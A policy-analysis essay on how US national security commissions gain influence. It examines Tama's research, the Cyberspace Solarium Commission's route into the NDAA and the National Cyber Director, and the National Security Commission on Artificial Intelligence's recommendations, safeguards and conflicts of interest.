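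The two-year limit can also exclude later influence. Hastedt thought Tama overreached in claiming success for the Iraq Study Group, since Bush and Congress had rejected most of its main proposals. He added that the Iraq war was a different kind of crisis from a terrorist attack because it divided Americans rather than uniting them. Tama replied that senior officials from Obama's 2008 campaign had told him they deliberately based their Iraq plan on the group's report. This is direct evidence of influence, but the group reported in 2006 and Obama took office in January 2009, too late for Tama's adoption measure to count it. As Hastedt observed, other commissions with low scores might have had similar delayed effects.

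Dahl connected such delays to research on focusing events, sudden disasters that draw attention to a problem. This research found that a crisis is most likely to bring reform when proposals are already circulating. On this reading, the Hart-Rudman Commission's plan for a homeland security agency was useful after September 11 because it already existed. Tama agreed, and said his results supported two other conclusions from the same research: disasters make reform possible but don't guarantee it, and someone usually has to push a proposal past the remaining opposition. Arjen Boin and Paul 't Hart, who study how governments respond to crises, are more cautious about the idea that crises lead to reform. In *From crisis to reform*, written after the COVID-19 pandemic, they warn that research gives advocates of change little reason for great optimism.

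### Later tests and known limits

Tama has since extended the study. His dataset *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013) adds panels that reported up to January 2009 and lists a response rate of 79%. He used it in *Crises, Commissions, and Reform* (2014), which again concludes that commissions provide a focal point for reform after crises "with surprising frequency." The article also describes commissions as a tool presidents can use to assert power over agencies, because the reforms they inspire often centralize policymaking. The Robb-Silberman case fits that description well. But Tama did both studies, and most of the cases in the second were also in the first, so the article does not independently confirm the earlier finding. The data are public, so other researchers could check the results.

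An older study gives some support to the broader claim that commissions matter. In a 1975 book, Thomas Wolanin traced the government's response to 99 commissions and, by Tama's account, found that Congress or the executive branch acted on at least one important recommendation from about half of them. Wolanin's figure is not comparable to Tama's, because one important recommendation is an easier standard to meet than half of the important recommendations.

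Political polarization complicates the theory. Tama argues that polarization makes commissions more valuable, because elected officials can no longer reach agreement themselves. But in *The Power and Limitations of Commissions* (2011) he concludes that commissions usually can't overcome partisan divisions on prominent, intensely polarized issues. If both claims are true, commissions work best on subjects that voters and party leaders don't care about very much. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission followed one of the worst economic crises in American history, but its members still divided by party.

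Some crises don't lead to a commission. After the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, the Democratic speaker of the House and the Republican minority leader both raised the possibility of one, and Tama wrote in favor of it. But in May the Senate failed to pass the bill to create it, as Potter recounts in *We Don't Need a Commission to Study January 6*. Tama's data include only commissions that a president or Congress created, so they leave out crises that were too divisive for one. His adoption rate for crisis commissions therefore doesn't measure the chance that a new disaster will lead to reform.

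The Cyberspace Solarium Commission appears to have had more influence than the theory predicts. Congress created it without an immediate crisis and gave it a broad subject, so by all three of Tama's predictions it should have had little influence.

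## The view that good design can replace a crisis: the Cyberspace Solarium Commission

At the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's first meeting, outside experts on commissions told the members they were "attempting the impossible" because they wanted the influence of the 9/11 Commission without a September 11. Representative Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat on the commission, recalled the warning and called it cynical at a July 2020 hearing of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, *U.S. Cybersecurity Preparedness and H.R. 7331, the National Cyber Director Act* (2020). Less than six months later, Congress enacted about two dozen of the commission's recommendations in a single bill.

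The commission's members and staff credit its success to how they organized their work, especially their decision to write bills as well as recommendations. Most of the evidence comes from people who worked for the commission or for one of its legislators, including all ten interviewees named in FDD's memo. They know the commission's work best, but they also have an interest in concluding that it succeeded because of them.

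### Members and staff

Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican, wrote the legislation that created the commission, and Congress passed it in 2018 as part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019. Under the law, the commission was to seek a consensus on how to defend the country against major cyberattacks and to compare a list of strategies. According to *Senate Hearing 116-458*, these included deterrence, international norms and "persistent engagement," which means operating continually against foreign hackers instead of waiting for them to attack.

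Four of the 14 seats went to serving officials. Federal Times' *The US cyberspace commission is taking shape … slowly* lists them as the director of the FBI and the second-ranking officials at the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the office of the director of national intelligence. Giving officials seats was unusual. Suzanne Spaulding, a commissioner who had earlier run the government's main civilian cybersecurity unit, told FDD that a commission normally works in secret and then surprises the executive branch with its report. Agencies take months to review the proposals, and by then the administration is often over. An adviser to the commission thought the officials had a reason to take part, since Congress might otherwise pass laws they disliked.

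Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, co-chaired the commission. Langevin and Sasse were the other two legislators. The six outsiders included Tom Fanning, who ran a large electric utility, and Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency. The commissioners met weekly, and staff recall that both chairmen came to every meeting.

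Mark Montgomery, the executive director, was a retired rear admiral who had been policy director of the Senate Armed Services Committee, so he knew how a proposal gets into the NDAA. He chose a chief of staff from inside the government who could quickly arrange offices, a computer network and hiring. By his estimate, "a shocking number of commissions" spend 12 to 18 months on setup that should take two. The rest of the staff were detailees, contractors and policy specialists.

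### The contest between task forces

The commission took its name and method from Project Solarium, an exercise that President Eisenhower ordered in 1953. Three teams spent six weeks developing rival strategies toward the Soviet Union and then debated them for a day at the White House. Montgomery's staff likewise formed three task forces, each with its own strategy to develop. The first worked on disrupting attackers and punishing them, the second on defenses good enough to make attacks fail, and the third on international norms. A fourth group covered subjects that didn't fit the other three, such as election security.

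The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Final Report* (2020) describes more than 300 interview sessions over five months, most of them with people from industry. Montgomery estimated that about 30% of the recommendations came from such contacts. Independent critics, known as red teams, then looked for weaknesses in each strategy. In October 2019 the task forces defended their strategies at Fort McNair in Washington, using scenarios in which hackers attacked a fictional country's political institutions, armed forces, banks and infrastructure. The commissioners gave formal feedback on every strategy and its proposals, and the staff tabulated it and revised the recommendations.

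No team won, and the commission combined all three strategies into one it called "layered cyber deterrence," with the most emphasis on defense. This looks a lot like an ordinary compromise. It is also hard to show that the contest helped get proposals enacted, since Congress adopted individual proposals and not the strategy. In August 2021, Gallagher said it remained to be seen whether the strategy would influence the administration's thinking, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. The contest may have done more to improve the proposals' details. One task force leader told FDD that the proposals had to be specific enough for people to disagree with them.

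The commissioners also protected their agreement by leaving out proposals that divided them. On encryption and whether the police should be able to get into locked devices, they settled for a statement of principles. Samantha Ravich, one of the outside members, told FDD that when the commissioners couldn't agree on a proposal, they asked whether it was worth publishing a report with dissents that critics could exploit.

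### Turning recommendations into bills

The commission released its report, with 82 recommendations, in March 2020. The report opens with a short story set after a series of catastrophic cyberattacks, in which a Senate aide hurriedly drafts a new law and copies the preamble from legislation passed after September 11. The commission wanted Congress to have bills ready before such an attack happened.

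In July the staff published the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Legislative Proposals* (2020), which contains 54 draft laws and runs to more than 250 pages. The drafts cover about 50 of the commission's 82 recommendations, not 54 as FDD says. Some recommendations needed two drafts, a few shared one, and the last draft extended the life of the commission itself.

Montgomery writes in his cover letter that the staff consulted the commissioners regularly but that the commissioners did not edit or approve the drafts. This was probably useful because the staff could change a sentence to satisfy a congressional committee without asking 14 people to renegotiate their report.

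Draft legislation saves congressional staff work that might otherwise stop a proposal. Suppose a commission recommends that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps protect civilian networks, be able to find out who owns a vulnerable computer system. Without a draft, a sympathetic senator's aide would have to work out which law to amend, what records the agency could demand and from whom, what limits would protect privacy, and which committees could claim jurisdiction. Solarium's staff had a bill ready to give CISA subpoena power for this purpose, and Congress granted that power that winter.

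One of the commission's directors told FDD that "we considered legislation first," and that the staff wrote every recommendation with political compromise in mind. King, Gallagher and Inglis similarly described Congress as the commission's "customer" in testimony to senators. A staff that begins by asking what Congress might pass will leave out some measures it thinks the country needs, and this will make its adoption rate look better.

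### Getting the drafts into the defense bill

Solarium's four legislators could introduce the drafts themselves, whereas a commission of private citizens would have needed to find sponsors. Langevin chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee that handled cyber policy, and he presided over a House hearing on Solarium's findings after stating that he was a commission member. King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The commission's legislators also wrote to the appropriators.

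Even so, the work was slow. An NDAA amendment on a subject that another committee oversees generally needs that committee's consent. By late June 2020, senators had adapted more than 20 Solarium recommendations into amendments. King told reporters that the amendments he and his colleagues planned to offer that week had required 180 clearances from Republican and Democratic staff on House and Senate committees, according to FCW's *Lawmakers, White House square off over new cyber post* (2020).

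The bill became law on January 1, 2021. In a press release the next day, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021) counted 27 provisions that drew on 25 of its recommendations. FDD later put the number of provisions at 22 without explaining the difference. Twenty-five recommendations would be roughly 30% of the total, enacted in less than ten months. That is close to the average FDD gives for commissions that did not follow a crisis, although that average is based on Tama's measure, which is different.

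The press release describes each provision, so it is possible to sort them by what they did.

| Type of provision | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered a study, review or report | 11 | Whether the military needs a cyber reserve force |
| Ordered a plan or strategy | 4 | How to restart the economy after a major disruption |
| Created or changed an office, power, duty or program | 12 | A subpoena power for CISA |

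The commission had requested some of the studies, but others replaced stronger proposals. The staff had drafted bills to make defense contractors join a program for sharing threat intelligence and to require searches for intruders on their networks. Congress instead told the Pentagon to study whether either idea was feasible. A draft to create an integrated cyber center within CISA became a report about such a center.

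The White House had opposed some of these proposals. In July 2020 it threatened to veto the NDAA over several House provisions, including the contractor program and a shared system for threat information. It argued that they didn't respect the intelligence director's duty to protect sources and methods, according to Nextgov's *White House Cites Intel Sharing Efforts in NDAA Veto Threat* (2020). The commission's list of enacted provisions doesn't include the shared system.

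Enactment did not guarantee lasting results either. The successor body rated 35% of the original recommendations as fully implemented in 2025, down from 48% a year earlier (Ma, 2025, *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*).

### How the National Cyber Director became law

The commission's best-known proposal was for a National Cyber Director, a White House official who would advise the president on cybersecurity and coordinate the agencies that deal with it. In a speech printed in the Congressional Record as *National Cyber Director Act* (2020), Langevin traced the idea to a 2008 commission he had co-chaired at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He had then spent nine years trying to pass a bill to establish a White House cyber official.

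Presidents George W. Bush and Obama had cybersecurity coordinators, but no statute protected the job. In 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, abolished it, reportedly to remove "another layer of bureaucracy."

The commissioners argued over what to put in its place. Some wanted a new department of cybersecurity. Spaulding opposed this because the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the FBI would never hand over their own cyber work, so someone would still have to coordinate them with the new department. Ravich was initially skeptical of a White House post. King liked to say that the government needed "one throat to choke," meaning a single official to hold accountable. The commission eventually proposed an office within the Executive Office of the President, led by a Senate-confirmed director. Confirmation would give Congress an official it could question, and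 a statute would prevent a future national security adviser from closing the office, as Bolton had closed its predecessor.

Langevin introduced the proposal as a separate bill on June 25, 2020. It went to four House committees and died there, as LegiScan's *US HB7331* (2020) records. The House Rules Committee let him offer the same text as an amendment to the NDAA, and the House passed it as part of its version of that bill.

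Several people opposed or questioned the proposed office. King said that Robert O'Brien, Bolton's successor, was at least skeptical, but that the White House had sent nothing to explain why. At the July hearing James Comer, the senior Republican on the House Committee on Oversight and Reform, asked about the office's size and cost and whether it would duplicate existing ones. He also noted that it would limit a president's freedom to run the White House. Gallagher told him that a staff of about 75 would replace the 15 or so people already doing the work, at a cost of roughly $10 million to $15 million. Later in the hearing Jamil Jaffer, a law professor who had advised the commission, agreed that someone should lead cyber policy from the White House. But he objected to Senate confirmation, which he expected any president to resist, and to a staff of 75, about a third the size of the entire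 National Security Council staff. He suggested five to 15 people. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's main business lobby, endorsed the bill.

The Senate's version of the NDAA provided only for a study of whether the office was feasible. The two chambers settled the matter while negotiating the final text. Langevin gave much of the credit to Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chaired the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee and was not a commissioner. Rounds questioned the proposal closely, asked for more information and then pushed it through.

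The office survived, but with less authority than the commission had wanted. *The NDAA's National Cyber Director* (Chesney, 2020) compares the two versions. The table follows that analysis, except for the commission's position on budgets, which comes from Gallagher's testimony.

| Subject | The commission's aim | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Senate-confirmed director in the White House | The same, with up to 75 staff |
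| National cyber strategy | Lead the writing and updating of it | Offer "advice and consultation" |
| Agency budgets | Certify cyber spending and flag problems for the president | Review budgets and advise agency heads |
| Major cyberattacks | Coordinate the federal response | Lead the planning and make sure agencies follow the plans |
| Speaking for the government | Act as its single voice on cybersecurity, below the president | Join international meetings in coordination with the secretary of state |

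Chesney, a law professor, judged the result "more than half a loaf." He pointed to a little-noticed clause that lets the director issue regulations, which a bold director might use to expand the role. Lawfare's later article *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight* was less favorable, saying that the director has no independent legal authority and can only advise and coordinate, as most presidential aides do.

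Trump threatened to veto the NDAA for a reason unrelated to cybersecurity. He wanted the bill to repeal Section 230, the law that protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. The Senate passed the bill by 84 votes to 13 on December 11, according to The Hill's *Senate approves defense bill establishing cyber czar position*. Trump vetoed it, and the Senate completed the override on January 1 by 81 to 13. A separate bill for the new office would have been very unlikely to win two-thirds of both chambers against a president's wishes, but as part of the NDAA the proposal needed much less support of its own.

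President-elect Biden's aides didn't want the office either, arguing that coordination should stay with the National Security Council, according to TVNewsCheck's *Senate confirms Chris Inglis as Biden’s top cyber adviser*. Administrations of both parties had now resisted the proposal, so the dispute was mostly between Congress and the presidency. Biden nonetheless nominated Inglis, one of the Solarium commissioners, and the Senate confirmed him in June 2021. It was unclear at the time how Inglis would divide the work with Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber issues.

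It is hard to say how much credit the commission deserves. Langevin said in his speech that Bolton had "changed the equation" after nine years of failure. Until 2018, opponents could say that presidents would keep a cyber coordinator without a law. But Bolton's decision alone did not produce an office. Congress took more than two years to act, and in that time the commission gave the proposal Republican sponsors, an agreed text and a place in the defense bill.

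### What the commission couldn't get

The commission also wanted Congress to reorganize itself. Dozens of committees and subcommittees share responsibility for cybersecurity, which makes oversight confused and legislation slow. The commission proposed that each chamber give most of this work to a single select committee, modeled on the intelligence committees that Congress set up in the 1970s after investigating abuses by intelligence agencies.

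The staff drafted these resolutions as carefully as the rest of their work. The Senate committee would have 15 voting members, eight from the majority and seven from the minority. To reassure existing committees, the staff gave non-voting seats to the leaders of the Armed Services and Intelligence committees and excluded military and intelligence operations in cyberspace from the new committee's authority.

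The commission's design didn't help its proposal to change congressional committees. Each chamber sets its own committee structure, so the commission couldn't attach the proposal to the NDAA and needed the support of party leaders and the committees that would lose jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission* had noted that the change would probably mean reorganizing existing committees. Having legislators as commissioners didn't help much, because their own colleagues would lose authority. King said that collecting 180 clearances had only strengthened his belief in the reform, but the people whose clearance he had needed had reason to oppose it.

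The commission's successor body, in its third year of tracking the recommendations, listed the select committees as the only one facing "significant barriers," according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. It said that draft language was available in case an emergency created the political will, so Solarium's own supporters had concluded that they would need a crisis for this proposal, at least.

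Other proposals that failed included a national law on notifying people of data breaches and a Bureau of Cyber Statistics, which would have collected data on attacks. Both had draft bills, so good drafting is evidently not enough when a proposal lacks support for other reasons.

### The 2016 commission

Before Solarium, another commission had also reported on cybersecurity in an election year. President Obama created the Commission on Enhancing National Cybersecurity by executive order in February 2016. Its 12 members, led by Tom Donilon, Obama's former national security adviser, had backgrounds in business, universities and government, and none was a sitting legislator. They delivered 16 recommendations and 53 more detailed "action items" on December 1, seven weeks before Donald Trump took office.

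The president who had asked for the advice had almost no time to use it, and his successor, Trump, had no stake in it. The commission wanted to raise the rank of the White House's top cybersecurity aide, the cybersecurity coordinator, but Bolton abolished the job about 17 months after the commission reported. Some of the advice matched later policy. In May 2017 Trump ordered federal agencies to use cybersecurity guidelines from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as the commission had urged, although the new administration might have done this anyway.

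Solarium's supporters can cite Donilon's panel as a commission on the same subject that lacked Solarium's design, but the two also differed in timing. Solarium reported in March, early enough to use a full NDAA cycle before the presidency changed hands, and its main proposals were law by Inauguration Day. Its staff also wrote a transition guide for the new administration. If Donilon's panel had reported nine months earlier, Obama could have carried out more of its recommendations by executive order, but Trump could have revoked those orders. Having sitting legislators as members would have given the panel a way to get more durable results through legislation, so design and timing probably both mattered.

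### Other explanations for Solarium's success

FDD acknowledges that Solarium was lucky in its subject. Democrats and Republicans had no fixed positions on most cybersecurity questions, and a staff member described the commission as starting with an "unusual blank page." The commission's own drafts support this explanation. Five dealt with elections, campaigns or political advertising, where the parties were more suspicious of each other. None of the five is among the 27 provisions that Congress enacted, although the same staff had written them and the same legislators were available to sponsor them. Election law is also further from defense, which could explain the omission, but the NDAA included cybersecurity lessons in schools and a strategy for securing email.

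A nonpartisan subject can't be the whole explanation, though, because cybersecurity had been fairly nonpartisan for decades. In its report, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission complained of 50 years of studies with "overwhelming expert consensus but limited policy action." In 1996, for example, the Defense Science Board noted that its panels had made similar recommendations for three years in a row.

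The COVID-19 pandemic may have helped the commission by disrupting lobbying. Montgomery told FDD that the shutdowns left legislators with fewer proposals to choose from when they looked for material to put in the NDAA, and Solarium's were ready to use. This is plausible, but no other source confirms it. The pandemic also hurt the commission, which released its report in the last week before the House shut down, timing that Gallagher called unfortunate. But it gave supporters an argument. Carolyn Maloney, who chaired the July hearing, opened it by recalling that intelligence agencies had warned in 2019 of a pandemic, and asked what other warnings the country was ignoring. If this persuaded anyone, Solarium benefited from a crisis in another field.

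The SolarWinds breach is a less likely cause. Russian intelligence officers had hidden malicious code in updates from SolarWinds, a Texas software company, and used it to enter the networks of several federal agencies. The public learned of the breach on December 13, 2020, two days after the Senate had passed the NDAA. The news could have affected only the override vote, in which the bill got slightly fewer Senate votes than it had at passage. SolarWinds and the attacks that followed probably helped later proposals. Robert Morgus, a senior director at the commission, said in August 2021 that the growing number and severity of attacks had turned it into more of a "crisis commission," MeriTalk reported.

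Congress may also have been ready to act on cybersecurity without outside advice. According to the commission's press release, committees, members and their staff developed another 50 cyber provisions in the same NDAA. Solarium therefore produced only about a third of the total, and legislators might have enacted some of its milder proposals without it. Jaffer, who disagreed with the commission about the Cyber Director, still thought its work was having a real effect. In *Prepared Statement of Jamil N Jaffer on U S Cybersecurity Preparedness* (2020), he attributed this to the commission's clear, practical recommendations and the reputations of its members and staff.

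Congress may also have chosen the proposals that powerful groups could accept. Most of the enacted provisions gave agencies new powers or programs, or required them to study an issue. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Model Legislative Text* lists drafts from the 2020 report that still await enactment. Several would put new demands on companies, including security labels for products, notice of data breaches, and cybersecurity reporting and testing by publicly traded firms. The pattern is not perfect, since the list also includes an apprenticeship program that is unlikely to have threatened anyone. Still, the pattern suggests that skilled drafting and well-placed sponsors work best for proposals that few powerful interests oppose.

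## The view that influence follows the interests behind a commission: the US commission on AI and security

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's results also fit the less flattering view that a commission succeeds when it recommends what powerful people already want. On this view, legislators and officials create a commission to build support for a policy they favor, companies with a stake in it supply members and expertise, and the report seldom changes anyone's mind.

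The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is a good test of this view. A former chief executive of Google led it, executives from four companies that compete for Pentagon contracts sat on it, and Congress enacted some of its advice before the commission finished its final report.

### Mandate, members and staff

Representative Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, introduced a bill to create the commission in March 2018. She and Jim Langevin, the Democrat who later sat on the Solarium Commission, got it into the NDAA for fiscal year 2019. The law required the commission to consider how to "advance the development of artificial intelligence" for national security. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, the commission also had to consider ethics, the risks of military AI and the implications for international law. Congress had therefore set the general direction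 before anyone joined. The members could recommend safeguards, but advising the country to slow down would have fit poorly with their mandate.

Members of Congress chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one, according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). Unlike Solarium, the commission had no serving legislators.

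| Background | Commissioners |
|---|---|
| Large cloud computing companies | Eric Schmidt (chair, formerly Google), Andrew Moore (Google), Andy Jassy (Amazon), Safra Catz (Oracle), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) |
| Technology investment | Gilman Louie (Alsop Louie Partners), Christopher Darby (In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies) |
| Universities and research institutes | Steve Chien (Jet Propulsion Laboratory), Kenneth Ford (Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition), José-Marie Griffiths (Dakota State University), William Mark (SRI International), Jason Matheny (Georgetown University) |
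| Former senior officials | Robert Work (vice chair, formerly deputy secretary of defense), Katharina McFarland (formerly assistant secretary of defense), Mignon Clyburn (formerly Federal Communications Commission) |

The commission's charter estimated a budget of $5 million a year and a staff of 26. NSCAI's *Final Report* lists 44 staff members besides interns, including three military officers and a two-person legislative affairs team. Some of the 44 were on loan from agencies. Ylli Bajraktari, the executive director, had worked for Robert Work at the Pentagon and then as chief of staff to President Trump's national security adviser, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Ylli Bajraktari*. Amy Zegart, whose research found little action on intelligence reform proposals, is listed among the outside contributors.

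The commission also asked for advice on how to succeed. Tama and Kirchhoff (2019) provided it in a January 2019 memo, *What Makes Commissions Successful*, which gave the exact figures that FDD later summarized loosely. Within two years of a report, the government had fully adopted 56% of crisis commissions' main recommendations and partly adopted another 15%. For agenda commissions, the figures were 31% and 17%. Tama and Kirchhoff classed NSCAI as an agenda commission and told it to expect some government action on about half of its recommendations. EPIC, the privacy group that sued the commission, later obtained the memo, but most of the practical advice on staffing and building coalitions was blacked out. Kirchhoff was by then running a project at Schmidt Futures, the chairman's philanthropic organization.

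### Advice in installments

Tama and Kirchhoff described the interim and final reports as a commission's two big moments. NSCAI issued an interim report with 27 preliminary judgments in November 2019 and a 756-page final report in March 2021, but it created more such moments by also publishing sets of recommendations in March, July and October 2020.

NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explains why the commission published recommendations early. AI was changing quickly, and Congress would spend 2020 writing budgets and a defense bill, so holding finished ideas for a year would waste them. The commissioners released the first set shortly after the president's budget request, with a table of proposed spending and an appendix of draft legislation. They chose subjects that were urgent, fundamental or "ripe for action."

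The commission's recommendations had a short route into law because the members of Congress who created it also sponsored its proposals and oversaw its work. Langevin's House Armed Services subcommittee also handled emerging technology, and Stefanik was its senior Republican. They sponsored 11 amendments to the fiscal 2021 NDAA based on the March recommendations, mostly about hiring and training people who understand AI. In September they held a hearing on the commission's progress, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* (2021). In her testimony, Griffiths named the provisions she wanted to survive negotiations with the Senate.

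Because the commission reported in stages, it could seek to get its recommendations into two annual defense bills (NDAAs). If it had waited for the final report, it would have had only the fiscal 2022 bill, which became law almost three months after the commission closed on October 1, 2021. Bajraktari planned to promote the report until the commission closed. Defense Daily reported that he hoped to get "low-hanging fruit" into the NDAA and wanted the White House and congressional leaders to take charge of the "big moves."

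The method also has drawbacks. A commission that looks for subjects on which the government is ready to act will find many on which officials already agree, which will make its early record look better. It also has to make recommendations before finishing its research, although NSCAI reserved the right to revise its advice. Congress later created its biotechnology commission on much the same model.

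### How many recommendations became law

The best available count comes from the commission itself, which said Congress had put 19 of its recommendations into the fiscal 2021 NDAA, according to WIRED. In its closing statement, the commission gave the number as "over 19," according to ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted*.

A much larger figure, about 190, also circulates. It seems to come from *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), an item in the AI newsletter The Batch, which reports that the commission's recommendations appeared in "over 190 laws" in 2021 and credits WIRED. But WIRED's article gives 19 and never mentions 190, and the newsletter item also quotes the commission's spokesperson as saying 19. The larger figure is probably "over 19" with a zero added by mistake and should not be used.

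Work told the House subcommittee that the commission had published more than 80 recommendations by September 2020. Nineteen would be less than a quarter of them, well below the half that Tama and Kirchhoff predicted. But their figure covers two years, includes action by agencies and counts only the recommendations a report emphasizes. The commission's own count of 19 covers a single bill.

### What passed and what stalled

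The first successes were mostly small changes to how the Pentagon hires, trains and organizes people. The fiscal 2021 law provided for testing recruits' computational thinking, training personnel departments to recruit AI specialists and using an exchange program to bring in staff from technology companies. The commission had also wanted the director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the office then responsible for spreading AI through the armed forces, to report to the secretary of defense. Congress had the director report to the deputy secretary instead.

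In 2021 Langevin and Stefanik offered another 11 amendments based on the commission's work, and the full committee approved them by voice vote, according to a statement from Langevin's office on Vote Smart. Stanford HAI's *Summary of AI Provisions from the National Defense Authorization Act 2022* (2022) lists similar changes in the final law, such as courses on new technology for generals and senior civilians. The law also required the government's personnel office to set up job categories for software and data specialists. The House had already passed that proposal as a separate bill, MeriTalk reported.

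Larger proposals had a more mixed record. The table sorts the main ones by who stood to gain, which should matter if influence follows interests.

| Proposal | Who stood to gain | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| AI recruiting, training and staff exchanges | The Pentagon and companies in the exchange | Enacted for fiscal 2021 and 2022 |
| Shared Pentagon platform for AI projects, using commercial cloud services | Cloud and AI companies, military users | The fiscal 2022 NDAA made it easier to contract with AI companies through an existing platform program |
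| Federal support for chip production | Chip makers, the Pentagon | Authorized in the fiscal 2021 NDAA, funded by the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 |
| National AI Research Resource, offering computing power and data to researchers | Universities, small firms, cloud companies | A task force under the fiscal 2021 NDAA, then a pilot in 2024 |
| Nondefense AI research spending of $32 billion a year by 2026 | Universities, laboratories, companies | Bajraktari was still requesting it after the 2022 act |
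| Digital Service Academy | Agencies short of technical staff | No academy has opened |
| White House technology council | Officials who wanted a national technology strategy | Bajraktari was still requesting it after the 2022 act |

The academy, one of the commission's most original ideas, would have given students a technical education in return for several years of work as civil servants, much as graduates of the military academies owe service as officers. Clyburn presented it to the House subcommittee along with a reserve corps of technologists who would work for the government 38 days a year. Neither idea had obvious opponents, but an academy needs a campus, a faculty and a permanent budget. Its graduates would also have worked across government, while the commission's strongest supporters sat on the armed services committees. Schmidt told Langevin that those two committees generally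 controlled the commission's subject. Work added that the staff had also approached the intelligence committees and those responsible for the federal workforce.

Chip subsidies are the commission's largest apparent success but the hardest to attribute to it, because many others were also pushing for them. Chip companies wanted the money, defense officials worried about relying on factories in Taiwan, and shortages during the pandemic gave legislators a reason to act.

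The interests view explains the successes better than the failures. A $32 billion research budget would have pleased universities and the commissioners' own companies, and VentureBeat quotes the final report as calling its $40 billion request a "modest down payment." Congress did not provide the money. *Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*, submitted to a Senate forum after the CHIPS act passed, repeats the request for the $32 billion, the research resource and the technology council. Zegart's prediction that resistance grows with the size of a proposed change fits these cases better than the interests view does.

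### Advice on testing, reliability and human control

The commission also recommended safeguards. In March 2020 it advised agencies to document how they build AI systems, so that auditors can trace a failure to the data, the model or the system around it, and to check whether they had the right experts to buy AI responsibly. The final report went further. EPIC's *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) lists mandatory risk assessments, an independent auditor for AI systems, a larger role for the government's privacy and civil liberties board, and a task force to propose legal restrictions.

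Congress enacted some of this advice in a mild form. Section 235 of the fiscal 2021 NDAA required the Pentagon to assess whether it could ensure that the AI it acquired was ethically and responsibly developed, a requirement that resembles the March proposal. In late 2021 Congress was considering two stronger measures, according to WIRED. One would have required a senior leader in each military service and security agency to work full time on responsible AI, and the other would have required formal assessments of the risks to privacy and civil liberties from AI systems involving people in the United States. Neither appears in Stanford's summary of the law that passed. A year later the Advancing American AI Act, part of the fiscal 2023 NDAA, required the White House budget office to consider the commission's recommended practices when writing guidance for agencies.

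Section 247 of the fiscal 2022 law could have mattered more. It required the secretary of defense to tell Congress whether the department would carry out each recommendation the final report had made to it, with a plan for those it accepted and a reason for those it refused. The department had to report and brief Congress at least once a year for two years. The requirement covered recommendations on testing and reliability as well as hiring, and few commissions have been guaranteed such a response. But it did not guarantee implementation, since the department could decline anything it considered unwise or infeasible.

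On human control of weapons, the commission mostly endorsed existing policy. Its draft report opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and would have allowed their use if commanders authorized it in accordance with international law, according to The Batch's *National Security Commission on AI*. Since 2012, Pentagon policy had required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The commission also advised American leaders to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, which The Cipher Brief described as one of its most dramatic recommendations. This was already US policy too, but the commission also wanted similar commitments from Russia and China. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Others had urged the same commitment, so the commission's influence on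 the agreement is uncertain.

A month later, a bipartisan House task force on AI recommended "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy, according to The Washington Times (2024). Nearly four years after the commission's report, the task force evidently thought Congress was not watching the policy closely enough.

The safeguards that passed generally required officials to study, consider or explain something. Some of the measures promoting AI did the same, but others changed who reported to whom, who could contract with whom and what recruits had to be tested on. This difference is the best evidence in the commission's record for the view that influence follows interests. The commission contributed to the difference by not proposing binding limits on the use of AI, as EPIC had urged it to do.

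### The charge of conflicts of interest

The four cloud companies represented on the commission were competing for Pentagon business, including a contract called JEDI worth up to $10 billion. Schmidt sat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, until 2019, and later invested in Rebellion Defense, a Pentagon contractor. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute at New York University, told WIRED that she saw "an extraordinarily conflicted quasi-government body" writing policy that could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. She had helped organize protests at Google against a military AI project.

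Bajraktari replied that most of the commissioners did not come from the technology industry and that the commission had consulted hundreds of companies and academics, as well as foreign allies. His first point is true if "industry" means the big cloud companies, which account for five of the 15 members. It is still true, but only narrowly, if the two investors are counted as well, making seven.

The usual remedies for a conflict of interest are disclosure and recusal, and the commission used both to some extent. A spokesperson for Schmidt said that he had filed the required ethics forms and that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed them. EPIC's lawsuit forced the release of commissioners' forms, but the details were redacted, so the public could not check them. Moore and Horvitz abstained on two chapters of the final report because of perceived conflicts, according to VentureBeat. But a member who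 abstains at the end may already have spent two years helping to decide which subjects the commission would study and which solutions it would consider.

There is a real argument for having such people on a commission, because in 2018 much of the country's practical knowledge of large AI systems was inside a few companies. A panel without that knowledge might have recommended things that couldn't be built or missed what the Pentagon was doing badly. Michèle Flournoy, a former undersecretary of defense, called the result "probably the most important commission report since the 9/11 Commission," according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021). Horvitz, who led the work on trustworthy AI, said he found all the commissioners committed to the country's security, whatever their affiliation.

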